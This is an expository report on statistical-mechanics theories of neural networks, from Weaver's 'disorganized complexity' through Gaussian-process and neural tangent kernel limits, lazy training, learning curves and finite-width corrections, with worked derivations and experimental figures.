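# Statistical theories of neural networks and the limits of averaging

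## What is disorganized complexity, and why apply the idea to neural networks?

Artificial neural networks are the mathematical functions behind most current artificial intelligence. Each one consists of many simple computing elements with numbers on the connections between them, and a training procedure sets those numbers from examples. Engineers can read every number in a trained network, but they still have little theory of why the network computes the function it does. Since the 1980s, physicists and mathematicians have tried to develop such a theory by borrowing from statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that derives the pressure of a gas from the motion of its molecules. Physicists work with averages over all the molecules rather than following each one, and when there are enough molecules, the averages hardly vary.

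Whether the method suits neural networks depends on how much a trained network is like a gas. Warren Weaver, a mathematician at the Rockefeller Foundation, gave us a good vocabulary for that question in an essay that predates these networks.

### Weaver's three classes of problem

Weaver (1948), in *Science and Complexity*, sorted scientific problems by the kind of method that solves them. Physical science before 1900 dealt mainly with problems of simplicity, which involve two variables, or at most three or four. His example is the motion of a single ball on a billiard table, which classical mechanics can predict. Two or three balls are much harder to analyze. Ten or fifteen are unmanageable, but only because the calculation takes too much labor, since the theory of each collision is well known.

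Weaver then imagined a large table with millions of balls, which makes the problem easier again. One cannot trace the history of a particular ball, but one can calculate how many balls per second hit a stretch of rail on average, or how far a ball typically rolls before another hits it. This is disorganized complexity. Weaver's exact criterion is that the number of variables is very large, each variable behaves erratically or in an unknown way, and the system as a whole still has orderly average properties. *Disconnected, fragmented, or united* (2015), a review of network science, gives the gas theory of Boltzmann, Maxwell and Gibbs as the classic case.

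Having many parts is not enough to meet the criterion. Weaver gave the example of lining the balls up parallel to one rail and starting them all rolling at right angles to the row. They never hit each other or touch two of the four rails, so the statistical answers are wrong even though the table and the balls are the same as before. Statistical answers can still be right when little is known about the individual parts. A life insurance company doesn't know when any one customer will die and has no theory of fatal accidents, yet it stays solvent because it knows how often deaths occur.

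Weaver's remaining class is organized complexity. Its problems roughly occupy a middle region between a few variables and astronomically many, but he thought the number mattered less than the fact that the factors are "interrelated into an organic whole". His examples include why an evening primrose opens when it does, what the price of wheat depends on, and how genes express themselves in an adult organism. He also described two chemical substances whose molecules have the same atoms in mirror-image arrangements, one a poison and the other harmless. Any statistic that ignores the arrangement, such as the average mass of the atoms, is identical for the two. Weaver said science had to learn to deal with such problems within fifty years, and he expected electronic computers and mixed teams of specialists to help.

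### Why averages settle down, and when they don't

The insurance example takes only a little arithmetic. Let a company sell $N$ one-year policies, each with probability $p = 0.01$ of a claim. If the claims are independent, the company expects $Np$ of them, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{Np(1-p)}$. Relative to the expected number, the typical error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{Np}},$$

which shrinks as one over the square root of $N$. With 100 policies the company expects one claim, give or take one, and that is no basis for a business. With a million policies it expects 10,000, give or take about 100.

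Now let the claims depend on each other, as they do in an epidemic. If every pair of policies has correlation $\rho$, the variance of the claim rate is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{N}\,\bigl[\,1 + (N-1)\rho\,\bigr],$$

and as $N$ grows this tends to $\rho\,p(1-p)$ instead of zero. A correlation of 0.01 looks negligible. It is enough to keep the typical error at about 100 percent of the expected number of claims, however many policies the company sells.

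Averaging can work even when the parts of a system depend on each other. Gas molecules collide constantly, but each one's influence fades over a short distance, so a liter of gas contains a vast number of nearly independent patches and the square-root rule still holds. The rule breaks down when dependence extends across the whole system. Averaging fails for a different reason with the mirror-image poison, where the averages are steady but leave out the arrangement that makes the substance poisonous.

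### A network in outline

A unit, or neuron, adds up its incoming signals, each multiplied by a number called a weight, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function that acts roughly as a threshold. Units working in parallel form a layer. The number of units in a layer is its width, and the number of layers is the network's depth. With one internal ("hidden") layer of width $n$, a network computes

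$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i\,\phi(w_i \cdot x),$$

where $x$ is the input (the pixels of an image, say), $w_i$ holds the incoming weights of unit $i$, $a_i$ is its outgoing weight and $\phi$ is the nonlinear function. Weights and thresholds together are the parameters, written $\theta$. The largest networks already had more than 100 billion of them when Roberts and Yaida (2021) wrote *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, a book-length attempt to treat networks as physicists treat matter.

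Training starts from random weights and reduces the loss, a measure of error on the training examples. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, write it in the usual way, as an average over examples:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{\mu=1}^{P} \ell\bigl(f_\theta(x_\mu),\, y_\mu\bigr).$$

Here $P$ is the number of examples, $y_\mu$ is the right answer for input $x_\mu$, and $\ell$ measures the error of one prediction. Gradient descent then repeatedly moves the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, $\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla L(\theta_t)$, where $\eta$ sets the step size. In practice, each step uses only a random batch of the examples. The seed is the number that fixes the random choice of initial weights and data order. Training the same way with another seed produces different weights.

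A feature is, loosely, a property of the input that the network's internal activity represents, such as an edge at a certain angle in an image. Researchers have no agreed formal definition, and *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists the definition among the field's open problems. Researchers agree more about feature learning. At a minimum, the hidden units' activity on a given input has to change during training.

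A model can fit data without any such change, by reweighting fixed features. Its behavior then depends on a kernel, a function $K(x, x')$ that gives the similarity of two inputs. The simplest kernel is the dot product $x \cdot x'$. The model's prediction for a new input is a weighted sum of that input's similarities to the training examples, so the choice of kernel determines in advance which patterns the model learns easily and which require a lot of data. Theorists like these models largely because they can be solved almost completely.

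### Ensembles, order parameters and self-averaging

Physics and neural network research have shared ideas since at least 1982, when John Hopfield modeled memory as a physical system with many interacting parts. In 1985 Daniel Amit, Hanoch Gutfreund and Haim Sompolinsky analyzed memory networks with methods developed for disordered magnets, and in 1988 Elizabeth Gardner applied the same methods to the weights to calculate how much a network can store. Simon and colleagues trace today's physics of deep learning to this work.

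Huang and Deng match terms from neural networks to terms from statistical physics. The loss corresponds to energy, the weights to microscopic variables, the randomness of the training steps to temperature, and very large networks to the limit in which the number of particles goes to infinity. They add that the loss is not strictly an energy, since it depends on the data.

The rest of this report uses two terms from this tradition. An ensemble is the collection of all the systems that one random recipe could produce, together with their probabilities. An example is all the networks that one training recipe yields under different seeds. An order parameter is one of a few collective quantities that summarize the state of a system with many parts. The textbook example is the magnetization of a piece of iron. If $s_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$ depending on which way atom $i$ points, the magnetization is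 $m = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i s_i$, which is near zero in hot iron and far from zero in cold iron. For a network that learns from examples of a known rule, a common choice is the overlap between the network's weights and the weights that define the rule.

A quantity $X$ is self-averaging if its relative variance over draws from the ensemble vanishes as the system grows:

$$R_X(N) = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\mathbb{E}[X]^2} \;\longrightarrow\; 0 \quad \text{as } N \to \infty.$$

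One large system is then representative of the whole ensemble. The insurer's claim rate is self-averaging when claims are independent, because $R_X = (1-p)/(Np)$ falls to zero as $N$ grows. If claims have a correlation of 0.01, $R_X$ levels off near 0.99 and the claim rate is no longer self-averaging.

A system can have some quantities that depend on its details and others that averaging can predict. *Statistical mechanics of complex neural systems and high dimensional data* (Advani, Lahiri and Ganguli, 2013) analyzes a model network with random connections that can settle into many different steady patterns of activity. The detailed pattern depends on the particular connections and is hard to compute, but many quantities that average over all the neurons are the same for practically every draw of the connections. In the paper's analysis of learning, the training examples replace the connections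 as the source of randomness, and a few order parameters determine the learning error whatever the particular examples are. A theory of this kind can therefore predict a network's error closely without giving the value of any individual weight.

### Averages over units, over seeds and over inputs

Talk of "averaging" in this field covers three separate operations, and evidence about one is easily mistaken for evidence about another.

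An average over units is a sum across the hidden layer of a single network, like the sum over $i$ in the formula for $f(x)$ above. This kind of average comes closest to Weaver's billiard table. It is reliable if the units behave like many weakly dependent draws. They do at the start of training, because the weights are independent random numbers. Training then adjusts all the weights to the same data, and the units may not stay weakly dependent.

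An average over random seeds is an average over an ensemble of whole networks. Roberts and Yaida's main goal is to find the probability distribution of the trained function across this ensemble, given the data and the learning algorithm. Even if this distribution is exactly right, it can fail to show how the individual networks are organized. Swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, leaves the network's function unchanged. With the usual random initialization, units 17 and 18 therefore have identical statistics over seeds, even if in each trained network one of them responds to vertical edges and the other does nothing.

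Finally, the loss is an average over inputs for any network, even one that a programmer wired by hand, so a steady, predictable loss is not evidence that the units resemble a gas. Averaging can also hide large changes in ability. If a skill matters for one input in ten thousand, going from complete failure to complete success at it raises average accuracy by only a hundredth of a percentage point.

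### The charge against the statistical theories

This report tests the criticism that theories of large networks succeed only where networks resemble a gas. If the criticism is right, the theories describe networks before training, or networks whose internals barely change during training, but stop working well once training has built specific structure.

Theorists who apply statistical averaging to neural networks also describe its limits. Roberts and Yaida write that training tunes a network's components very finely, and that the network needs those particular tunings to produce useful output. They also concede that in the limit of infinite width, where the mathematics is easiest, averaging removes the correlations between neurons through which a network learns representations. Advani and colleagues point to a gap in the concepts borrowed from the physics of glasses. Biological neural networks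 serve a function, but the physics of glasses has no concept of function, since no process selected glasses to do anything.

In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) approach the question from complexity science. In a gas or a crystal, large-scale order arises from simple, nearly identical parts that follow simple rules. A language model gets its order from an external source, an enormous body of text, and training adjusts every component individually. They conclude that such a system has no obvious structure that arises on its own, as it does in collections of atoms. A simpler description may still be possible, because adapted systems can have global properties that make the microscopic details irrelevant, but anyone who claims to have found such a property has to show both that it exists and the mechanism that produces it.

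Weaver's term "disorganized complexity" rarely appears in this literature, and for most of these theories it is an outsider's interpretation. One exception is Li (2022), who in *Complexity from Adaptive-Symmetries Breaking* calls a deep network an organized complex system and contrasts it with the disorganized systems of ordinary statistical physics. He still builds a statistical-mechanical model of the network, with counterparts for the standard ingredients of the physics, and checks it against a 12-layer image classifier with about ten million weights. Simon and colleagues compare large-network limits to the ideal gas law and say they seek coarse aggregate statistics. They leave the meaning of what a network has learned mostly to mechanistic interpretability, the effort to reverse-engineer trained networks piece by piece. They compare that field to biology and their own to physics. This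 division of labor partly concedes the objection that averages miss what a network has learned. The organizers of the *AI Safety x Physics Grand Challenge*, a call for research projects, raise a related worry. They ask when linear or Gaussian approximations of networks can be trusted, and warn against mistaking an analogy for a universal law.

As it stands, though, the charge is too crude, because statistical physics has long handled systems whose units depend strongly on each other. The atoms in cold iron do so across the whole sample, and a single average still describes their state well because every atom plays the same role. Systems like Weaver's mirror-image molecules are harder, because their parts play different roles and the result depends on how they fit together. A statistical theory would refute the charge if it derived such an arrangement in a trained network, with particular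 groups of units doing particular jobs.

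## Why does a very wide network become predictable by averaging?

The most rigorous statistical theories let the width of a network's layers go to infinity. In that limit, the outputs of a randomly initialized network follow a known Gaussian distribution, and gradient descent becomes a kind of regression that can be solved exactly. Both results depend on averaging over units, but only the first requires the units to behave independently throughout.

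### A random layer is a sum of independent terms

Take the network with one hidden layer from the previous section and draw every weight independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. With the scale written out, the network computes

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i\,\phi(w_i \cdot x).$$

Let the input $x$ have length 1. Different units share no weights, so for a fixed input the $n$ terms are independent. Each has mean zero because $a_i$ does. A sum of $n$ such terms typically has size $\sqrt{n}$, so the factor in front keeps the output at order one, and the central limit theorem makes it Gaussian as $n$ grows. The same argument covers the outputs on any finite list of inputs taken together. A random function with that property is a Gaussian process, and two things specify it completely: its mean, which is zero here, and its covariance

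$$K(x,x') = \mathbb{E}_{w}\bigl[\phi(w\cdot x)\,\phi(w\cdot x')\bigr].$$

Radford Neal derived this result in the mid-1990s. *Posterior Inference on Shallow Infinitely Wide Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) gives his conditions: the output weights are independent with a common variance proportional to $1/n$, and the function $\phi$ is bounded. The limit on the variance matters because it stops a handful of units from dominating the sum. Later proofs also allow unbounded functions such as the popular ReLU, $\phi(z) = \max(0,z)$. For ReLU the covariance has a simple formula in terms of the angle $\omega$ between the two inputs:

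$$K(x,x') = \frac{1}{2\pi}\bigl[\sin\omega + (\pi-\omega)\cos\omega\bigr].$$

Identical inputs get a similarity of 0.5, perpendicular inputs 0.16 and opposite inputs zero.

The kernel of a random network is self-averaging, so it becomes predictable as the network gets wider. The network's output stays unpredictable because its spread over seeds doesn't shrink with width. In a single network, the average of $\phi(w_i\cdot x)\,\phi(w_i\cdot x')$ over the units estimates $K(x,x')$. For ReLU and $x = x'$, the relative variance of this estimate is $5/n$ at width $n$, so the typical error is 22 percent at a width of 100 and 2.2 percent at a width of 10,000.

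Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, extended the argument to deep networks, one layer at a time. Suppose the signals entering the units of one layer are independent Gaussian processes with covariance $K^{l-1}$. A unit in the next layer adds up $n$ independent terms, so its signal is Gaussian too, with covariance

$$K^{l}(x,x') = \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\phi(u)\,\phi(v)\bigr].$$

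Here $u$ and $v$ are Gaussian variables whose variances and covariance come from $K^{l-1}$, and $\sigma_w^2$ and $\sigma_b^2$ set the variance of the weights and thresholds. Repeating the step gives the kernel of the whole network.

Independence is harder to establish in the deeper layers, because all the units in a layer take their inputs from the same units below. At finite width, they share the random error in the lower layer's kernel, which makes them dependent even though they are uncorrelated. As the lower layer widens, self-averaging removes this error, so the units in the next layer become independent, as the argument requires.

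Conditioning the Gaussian process on training examples, by the usual rules for Gaussian distributions, gives predictions for new inputs without training any weights. Lee, Bahri and colleagues compared such predictions with those of fully connected networks trained in the ordinary way. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the Gaussian process classified 55.7 percent of test images correctly after 45,000 examples, compared with 53.1 percent for the best of the trained ReLU networks. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, the figures were 98.8 and 98.6 percent. For this kind of network and these tasks, training the hidden layers gave no visible advantage over leaving them random.

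### Why the weights hardly move

To follow training, let the steps of gradient descent be very small and use the squared error, $\ell = \frac{1}{2}(f-y)^2$. By the chain rule, the output on any input $x$ then changes at the rate

$$\frac{d f_t(x)}{dt} = -\frac{\eta}{P}\sum_{\mu=1}^{P}\Theta_t(x,x_\mu)\,\bigl[f_t(x_\mu)-y_\mu\bigr],$$

$$\Theta_t(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f_t(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f_t(x').$$

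Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) gave $\Theta$ its name in *Neural Tangent Kernel*. $\Theta$ measures how much a step that corrects the output on $x'$ also moves the output on $x$. The equation holds at any width, but it is generally hard to use because $\Theta_t$ is random at the start and changes as the weights change. Jacot and colleagues proved that, in the limit of infinite width, the kernel starts as a fixed function that depends only on the network's depth, its nonlinearity and the variance of its initial weights, and does not change during training.

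The network with one hidden layer shows why the starting value is fixed. Differentiating with respect to its two sets of weights gives

$$\Theta(x,x') = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl[\phi(w_i\cdot x)\,\phi(w_i\cdot x') + a_i^2\,\phi'(w_i\cdot x)\,\phi'(w_i\cdot x')\;x\cdot x'\Bigr].$$

This is an average over independent units, so the law of large numbers applies. The first term comes from training the outgoing weights and the second from training the incoming ones.

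To see why the kernel then stays fixed, suppose the width $n$ is 10,000, so that $\sqrt{n} = 100$, and training has to raise the output on some input by about 1.

1. Each weight starts with a size of about 1, and the derivative of the output with respect to it is about $1/100$.
2. Gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to that derivative, which here means by about 0.01, always in the direction that helps.
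3. Each move changes the output by about $0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.0001$, and 10,000 such changes add up to 1.

The output has changed by as much as it needed to, while a typical weight has changed by 1 percent. What remains is the effect of curvature, since moving a unit's incoming weights changes the effect of moving its outgoing weight. Per unit, this amounts to the product of the two moves divided by 100, or $0.01 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.000001$. Over 10,000 units it comes to at most about 0.01. Ignoring curvature therefore costs at most about 1 percent of the change in the output, and in general about $1/\sqrt{n}$. A very wide network follows its first-order Taylor expansion,

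$$f_t(x) \approx f_0(x) + \nabla_\theta f_0(x)\cdot(\theta_t-\theta_0),$$

which is linear in the weights, though still nonlinear in the input. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, proved that the gap between the network and this expansion stays of order $1/\sqrt{n}$ for the whole of training, provided that the loss is the squared error and the step size is below a threshold.

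In deeper networks, the 1 percent figure applies only to the first and last layers. A matrix between two hidden layers has $n^2$ weights contributing to the output, so each changes even less. Lee, Xiao and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers on 128 handwritten digits for about 131,000 steps. The relative change in the input and output weights fell as $1/\sqrt{n}$, while the relative change in the weights between hidden layers fell as $1/n$.

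### The trained function and the order of learning

Once $\Theta$ is constant, the equation for training is linear and has an exact solution. After long training, the prediction for a new input $x$ is

$$f_\infty(x) = f_0(x) + \Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\,\bigl[y - f_0(X)\bigr],$$

where $X$ stands for the training inputs, $y$ for their labels, $\Theta(X,X)$ for the $P \times P$ table of similarities among the training inputs and $\Theta(x,X)$ for the similarities between $x$ and each of them. This is regression with a fixed kernel, applied to whatever the initial function got wrong. Averaged over seeds, the terms with $f_0$ vanish and leave $\Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}y$. Individual networks scatter around that mean by an amount the theory also gives.

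Lee, Xiao and colleagues tested the formulas on 100 networks with three hidden layers of width 8,192, trained on 128 examples. The mean and spread of the networks' outputs followed the calculated curves throughout training. A wide residual network, a type common in computer vision, also stayed close to its linear approximation when trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. The approximation got worse with more training data and better with more width, so a network wide enough for a small dataset may be too narrow for a large one.

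These experiments also separated two sources of error, random initialization and training. Predictions were more accurate when the researchers used the particular network's initial kernel instead of the infinite-width kernel. A finite network's initial kernel differs from the infinite-width kernel by about $1/\sqrt{n}$ because its initial weights are random, whereas training shifted it by only about $1/n$. Theories of finite width try to calculate these deviations.

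The fixed kernel also determines the order in which a network learns. An eigenfunction $\psi_i$ of the kernel is a function that the kernel returns unchanged except for a factor, the eigenvalue $\lambda_i$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x'}\bigl[\Theta(x,x')\,\psi_i(x')\bigr] = \lambda_i\,\psi_i(x).$$

Any error on the training inputs is a sum of eigenfunctions, and each component shrinks separately, as $e^{-\eta\lambda_i t}$, so those with large eigenvalues disappear first. For a batch of 512 MNIST digits, Jacot and colleagues computed the three largest eigenvalues as 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The first eigenfunction is nearly constant, and errors along it shrink about 42 times as fast as errors along the second. When the inputs lie on a circle, the eigenfunctions are sines and cosines, and the eigenvalues almost always fall as frequency rises. The network therefore learns the broad shape of the target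 before the fine detail, and stopping the training early leaves out the detail, which is often noise.

Jacot and colleagues then trained networks of width 100, 1,000 and 10,000 on a target that differed from their initial function only along the second of these eigenfunctions. In theory, a network should move straight towards such a target without picking up any other component. Wider networks strayed less from that path. The narrower networks learned faster than predicted, probably because their kernels grew during training, which has the same effect as a larger step size.

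### Predicting the error on new data

The same eigenvalues determine how well a kernel method generalizes from $P$ examples. Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, describe the answer as a competition for a fixed budget. Each eigenfunction has a "learnability" between 0 and 1, and without regularization the learnabilities add up to exactly the number of training examples:

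$$q_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\kappa}, \qquad \sum_i q_i = P.$$

The second equation fixes the constant $\kappa$. The model learns eigenfunctions with eigenvalues well above $\kappa$ and misses those well below it. For a target $\sum_i v_i\psi_i$ and labels without noise, the expected squared error on new inputs is

$$E = \frac{P}{P-\sum_i q_i^2}\;\sum_i (1-q_i)^2\,v_i^2.$$

Simon, Dickens and colleagues proved the budget rule exactly. But to derive the error formula, they replaced the kernel's features with independent Gaussian variables that have the same statistics, and they justified this approximation by experiment.

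They compared the formula with ReLU networks of four hidden layers and width 500. The tasks included functions on a circle, a sphere and a hypercube, with results averaged over 30 random trials, and two-class problems from MNIST and CIFAR-10, with results averaged over 15. Measured test errors were close to the predicted curves in every case. On the eight-dimensional hypercube they varied the width, and the predictions remained informative down to 50 units per layer, where the random errors in the kernel are substantial. The theory is evidently useful even far from infinite width, at least on small tasks like these.

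The formula also implies that, for a target with a small enough eigenvalue, the first few examples make the error worse than having no data at all, because the model fits them with functions that are easier to learn. Simon, Dickens and colleagues confirmed this experimentally. The budget rule also limits how well a kernel can learn the parity task, in which the answer depends on whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. With 31 bits, any kernel that treats all directions of the input space alike needs at least 537 million examples, a quarter of all possible strings, to reduce the squared error to a quarter of its initial value.

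For image data, though, the researchers first had to extract the eigenvalues numerically from about 10,000 examples, which takes roughly as much computation as running the kernel regression itself. Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025) removed that step in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*. They approximated the eigenfunctions by polynomials and calculated the eigenvalues from the data's covariance matrix, which records how pairs of pixels vary together. With these and a breakdown of the target into the same polynomials, they predicted error curves for kernel regression on ImageNet and two other image datasets. The approximation assumes roughly Gaussian data and works better for complex photographs than for MNIST digits or tables of measurements.

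Karkada and colleagues also trained three-layer networks outside the limit, whose features changed during training. These networks still learned the polynomials in the order given by the kernel eigenvalues, but the time they needed grew as $\lambda^{-1/2}$ instead of the $1/\lambda$ expected for a fixed kernel.

### Lazy training and the scale of the output

Training is called lazy when gradient descent on a model follows nearly the same path as gradient descent on its linear approximation until training stops. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, showed that the underlying cause is a choice of scale rather than width itself. Practically any smooth model can be made lazy, including one with few parameters.

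The method is to start the model's output at zero and multiply it by a large number $\alpha$. To change the multiplied output by 1, the original output must change by only $1/\alpha$, so the weights move by about $1/\alpha$. The error from curvature grows with the square of that move, so it is about $1/\alpha^2$ in the original output and about $1/\alpha$ in the multiplied output. With $\alpha = 100$, the linear approximation is off by about 1 percent, as it was for the network of width 10,000.

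These two figures agree because dividing a sum over $n$ units by $\sqrt{n}$ is the same as averaging over the units and multiplying by $\sqrt{n}$. A network of width 10,000 with the usual scaling is therefore an average over its units with $\alpha = 100$ built in. At the start, the random signs of the initial weights hide this factor because they cancel and leave an output of order one. Dividing by $n$ instead removes the factor, and the hidden units can then change substantially at any width. Mean-field theories of feature learning start from this scaling. To find the boundary between a fixed kernel and feature learning in deep networks, Pehlevan and Bordelon (2023), in *Lecture Notes on Infinite-Width Limits of Neural Networks*, take the scaling that gives a fixed kernel and divide the output by a further factor $n^d$. In the limit, the kernel stays fixed for every $d$ below one half, and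 the features change at exactly one half.

Researchers disagree about how many practical networks are lazy. Lee, Xiao and colleagues took their experiments to suggest that a surprising number of realistic networks may be close to the linear regime, though they allowed that some layers of modern networks may be far from it. Chizat and colleagues found that convolutional networks, the standard type for images at the time, performed worse when made lazy, and they thought laziness was unlikely to explain the success of neural networks on hard tasks. Both findings can be true, because a network pushed into the linear regime can behave as the theory predicts and still work better outside it.

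### How well the limit fits Weaver's description

Independence between units matters at initialization, where the central limit theorem requires it to make the outputs Gaussian and the law of large numbers requires it to make the kernels converge. The units don't move independently during training, nor do they need to. If the 10,000 weights in the worked example had each moved by 0.01 in a random direction, their effects would mostly have cancelled, and the output would have changed by about 0.01 instead of 1. The kernel stays constant because every unit stays very close to its random initial state. The last step, from the kernel to the prediction, is linear algebra on the particular training examples and involves no averaging over units.

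An untrained wide layer meets Weaver's criterion for disorganized complexity about as well as a gas does. A lazily trained layer still meets it, since each unit looks almost the same as it did before training. Helias, Lindner and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lecture notes* that the network's internal representations don't depend on the training target in the Gaussian-process limit, and that the neural tangent kernel captures only weak dependence. What the network has learned consists of small, coordinated changes across all the units.

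Weaver's row of billiard balls, all rolling in step, shows how coordination can ruin a statistical calculation. Here the calculation still works, because coordination accounts for only about 1 percent of each weight and the theory includes its effect explicitly. But coordination stays that small only because of the factor of 100 in front of the average. Ten thousand units are enough to make a random layer predictable, but keeping the layer close to random while it learns also requires a particular choice of scale.

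## What do corrections for finite width add?

In the infinite-width limit with the usual scaling, the kernel never changes and the network learns no features. The most systematic way to account for finite width is to start from that limit and add corrections in powers of $1/n$, much as physicists correct the ideal gas law with terms for the forces between molecules. The first correction restores some dependence between units and lets the kernel change a little. But it describes only small departures from the limit, and researchers have tested it mainly on untrained networks.

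### A Gaussian with weak interactions

Physicists call a theory "effective" if it keeps only the few terms that matter at the scale of interest. To build one for a network, take one input and let $z_1, \dots, z_m$ be the signals entering $m$ units of a layer. Write their probability distribution over seeds as $e^{-S}$, up to a constant. Physicists call $S$ the action. At infinite width it is a sum of separate terms, one proportional to $z_i^2$ for each unit, so the units are independent Gaussians. Roberts and Yaida, whose book grew out of work with Boris Hanin, derive the next term:

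$$S = \frac{g}{2}\sum_i z_i^2 \;-\; \frac{v}{8}\sum_{i,j} z_i^2 z_j^2, \qquad v \propto \frac{1}{n}.$$

The products $z_i^2 z_j^2$ make the units dependent on each other. If one unit has an unusually strong signal, positive or negative, the others probably do too. In physics, a term like this represents an interaction between particles, and its coefficient $v$ is called a coupling. In a network, the term arises because random error from the layer below affects all the units in a layer.

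### Criticality at initialization

The corrections are useful only if the signals keep a reasonable size as they pass through the layers. If each weight has variance $C_W/n$ and, for simplicity, $\phi(z) = z$, then each layer multiplies the average squared signal by $C_W$. Over 50 layers, $C_W = 1.1$ multiplies it by about 117, and $C_W = 0.9$ shrinks it to about half a percent. Only $C_W = 1$ preserves it. For ReLU, which sets half the signals to zero, the value that preserves it is 2.

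Roberts and Yaida call this setting critical, by analogy with a magnet at the temperature that separates its two phases. Some nonlinear functions, including the sigmoid, have no critical setting. A deep network that starts far from criticality is very hard to train without other remedies, because its output either barely depends on the input or is extremely large.

### The depth-to-width ratio

Criticality fixes the average signal over seeds. Individual networks still scatter around that average, and the scatter builds up with depth. In a critical ReLU network, each hidden layer multiplies the kernel value $K(x,x)$ by an independent random factor with mean 1 and variance $5/n$, the same $5/n$ that appeared earlier for a single layer. For a network with $L$ layers, counting the output layer but not the input, the relative variance over seeds is therefore

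$$R = \Bigl(1+\frac{5}{n}\Bigr)^{L-1} - 1 \;\approx\; \frac{5(L-1)}{n}.$$

The approximation on the right is the first-order correction, which depends on depth divided by width, $r = L/n$, rather than on width alone. The factor is 5 for ReLU. Roberts and Yaida find 2 for linear units and 2/3 for tanh, a smooth S-shaped function.

Two examples give an idea of the range.

- The ReLU networks that Simon, Dickens and colleagues used to test their error formula had four hidden layers of width 500, so $r = 5/500 = 0.01$. The exact relative variance is 0.041 and the first-order value is 0.040. A typical network's kernel is about 20 percent away from the average, and the theory describes that scatter very well.
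- A ReLU network with 50 layers of width 100 has $r = 0.5$. The exact value is 9.9, about four times the first-order value of 2.45. A few seeds with enormous signals dominate the average, and the median network has a kernel less than a third as large.

If depth grows in proportion to width, $R$ tends to $e^{5r} - 1$ instead of zero, so the kernel is not self-averaging, however many units the network has. Roberts and Yaida therefore distinguish three kinds of network. The Gaussian limit describes networks with $r$ near zero, and the first correction describes those with small but nonzero $r$. Networks with large $r$ vary so much between seeds that no such description works. They say that most practical networks have a reasonably small $r$.

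They also estimate the best ratio of depth to width by finding the depth at which two halves of the output layer carry the most information about each other. With ten outputs, the best ratio is 0.016 for ReLU and 0.12 for tanh, or about 8 layers of ReLU and 60 of tanh at width 500. The estimate uses only untrained networks, so it is at best a rough guide to which networks will train well.

Finite-width corrections suggest why engineers can train very deep networks if they add residual connections, which pass a copy of each layer's input directly to its output. Suppose the copy carries 90 percent of the squared signal and the weights are rescaled to keep the network critical. By Roberts and Yaida's formula, the constant for ReLU falls from 5 to 0.41, and the best depth at width 500 rises from 8 layers to nearly 100.

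### The correction that lets the kernel move

So far the corrections concern random networks. To follow training, one also needs to know how the kernel responds to a step of gradient descent. The kernel is built from first derivatives of the output, so its change involves second derivatives. Roberts and Yaida collect them in an object they call the differential of the neural tangent kernel:

$$D(x;x',x'') = \sum_{a,b}\frac{\partial^2 f(x)}{\partial\theta_a\,\partial\theta_b}\,\frac{\partial f(x')}{\partial\theta_a}\,\frac{\partial f(x'')}{\partial\theta_b}.$$

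For the squared error, a small step changes the kernel by

$$\Delta\Theta(x,x') \approx -\frac{\eta}{P}\sum_{\mu=1}^{P}\bigl[f(x_\mu)-y_\mu\bigr]\bigl[D(x;x',x_\mu)+D(x';x,x_\mu)\bigr].$$

The labels $y_\mu$ appear on the right-hand side, so the network's measure of similarity between two inputs starts to depend on the task, which is impossible with a fixed kernel. The average effect of $D$ is of order $1/n$ and grows with depth, so $L/n$ controls it as well. A complete account at order $1/n$ also needs third derivatives. With these included, the trained function depends on the details of the learning algorithm, as it does in practice but not in the infinite-width limit.

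The same ratio thus controls how much a network can learn about its inputs and how much it varies between seeds, so both increase with depth at fixed width. Feature learning appears here as a small correction because the expansion starts from the lazy limit rather than from the mean-field scaling.

Roberts and Yaida report that they checked all their formulas numerically, but they chose not to print the plots. Guillen, Misof and Gerken (2025), in *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams*, published such a test for the kernels of untrained networks. They compared first-order corrections with averages over 100,000 or more random networks that used GeLU, a smooth relative of ReLU. At the fourth layer, the corrected kernels matched the sampled averages at widths of about 20 and above. For ReLU, they proved that the average of $\Theta(x,x)$ has no finite-width correction, although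 its value in individual networks still varies around that average.

Widths of 20 are far below those in practical use, so narrowness is not the main obstacle for the expansion. But Guillen and colleagues evaluated the kernels only at initialization, so the agreement with experiment doesn't show that a first-order theory can describe a network throughout a long training run.

### Networks as fields

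Physicists noticed that a nearly Gaussian distribution over functions is also the starting point of quantum field theory. Halverson, Maiti and Stoner worked out the correspondence in *Neural Networks and Quantum Field Theory* (2020). The network's output $f(x)$ corresponds to a field, and the input $x$ to a point in space. An infinitely wide network corresponds to particles that do not interact, and finite width adds interactions. The networks themselves are not quantum, but the two subjects share the mathematics of Gaussian integrals. This includes Feynman diagrams, which are a graphical way to keep track of the terms in a series.

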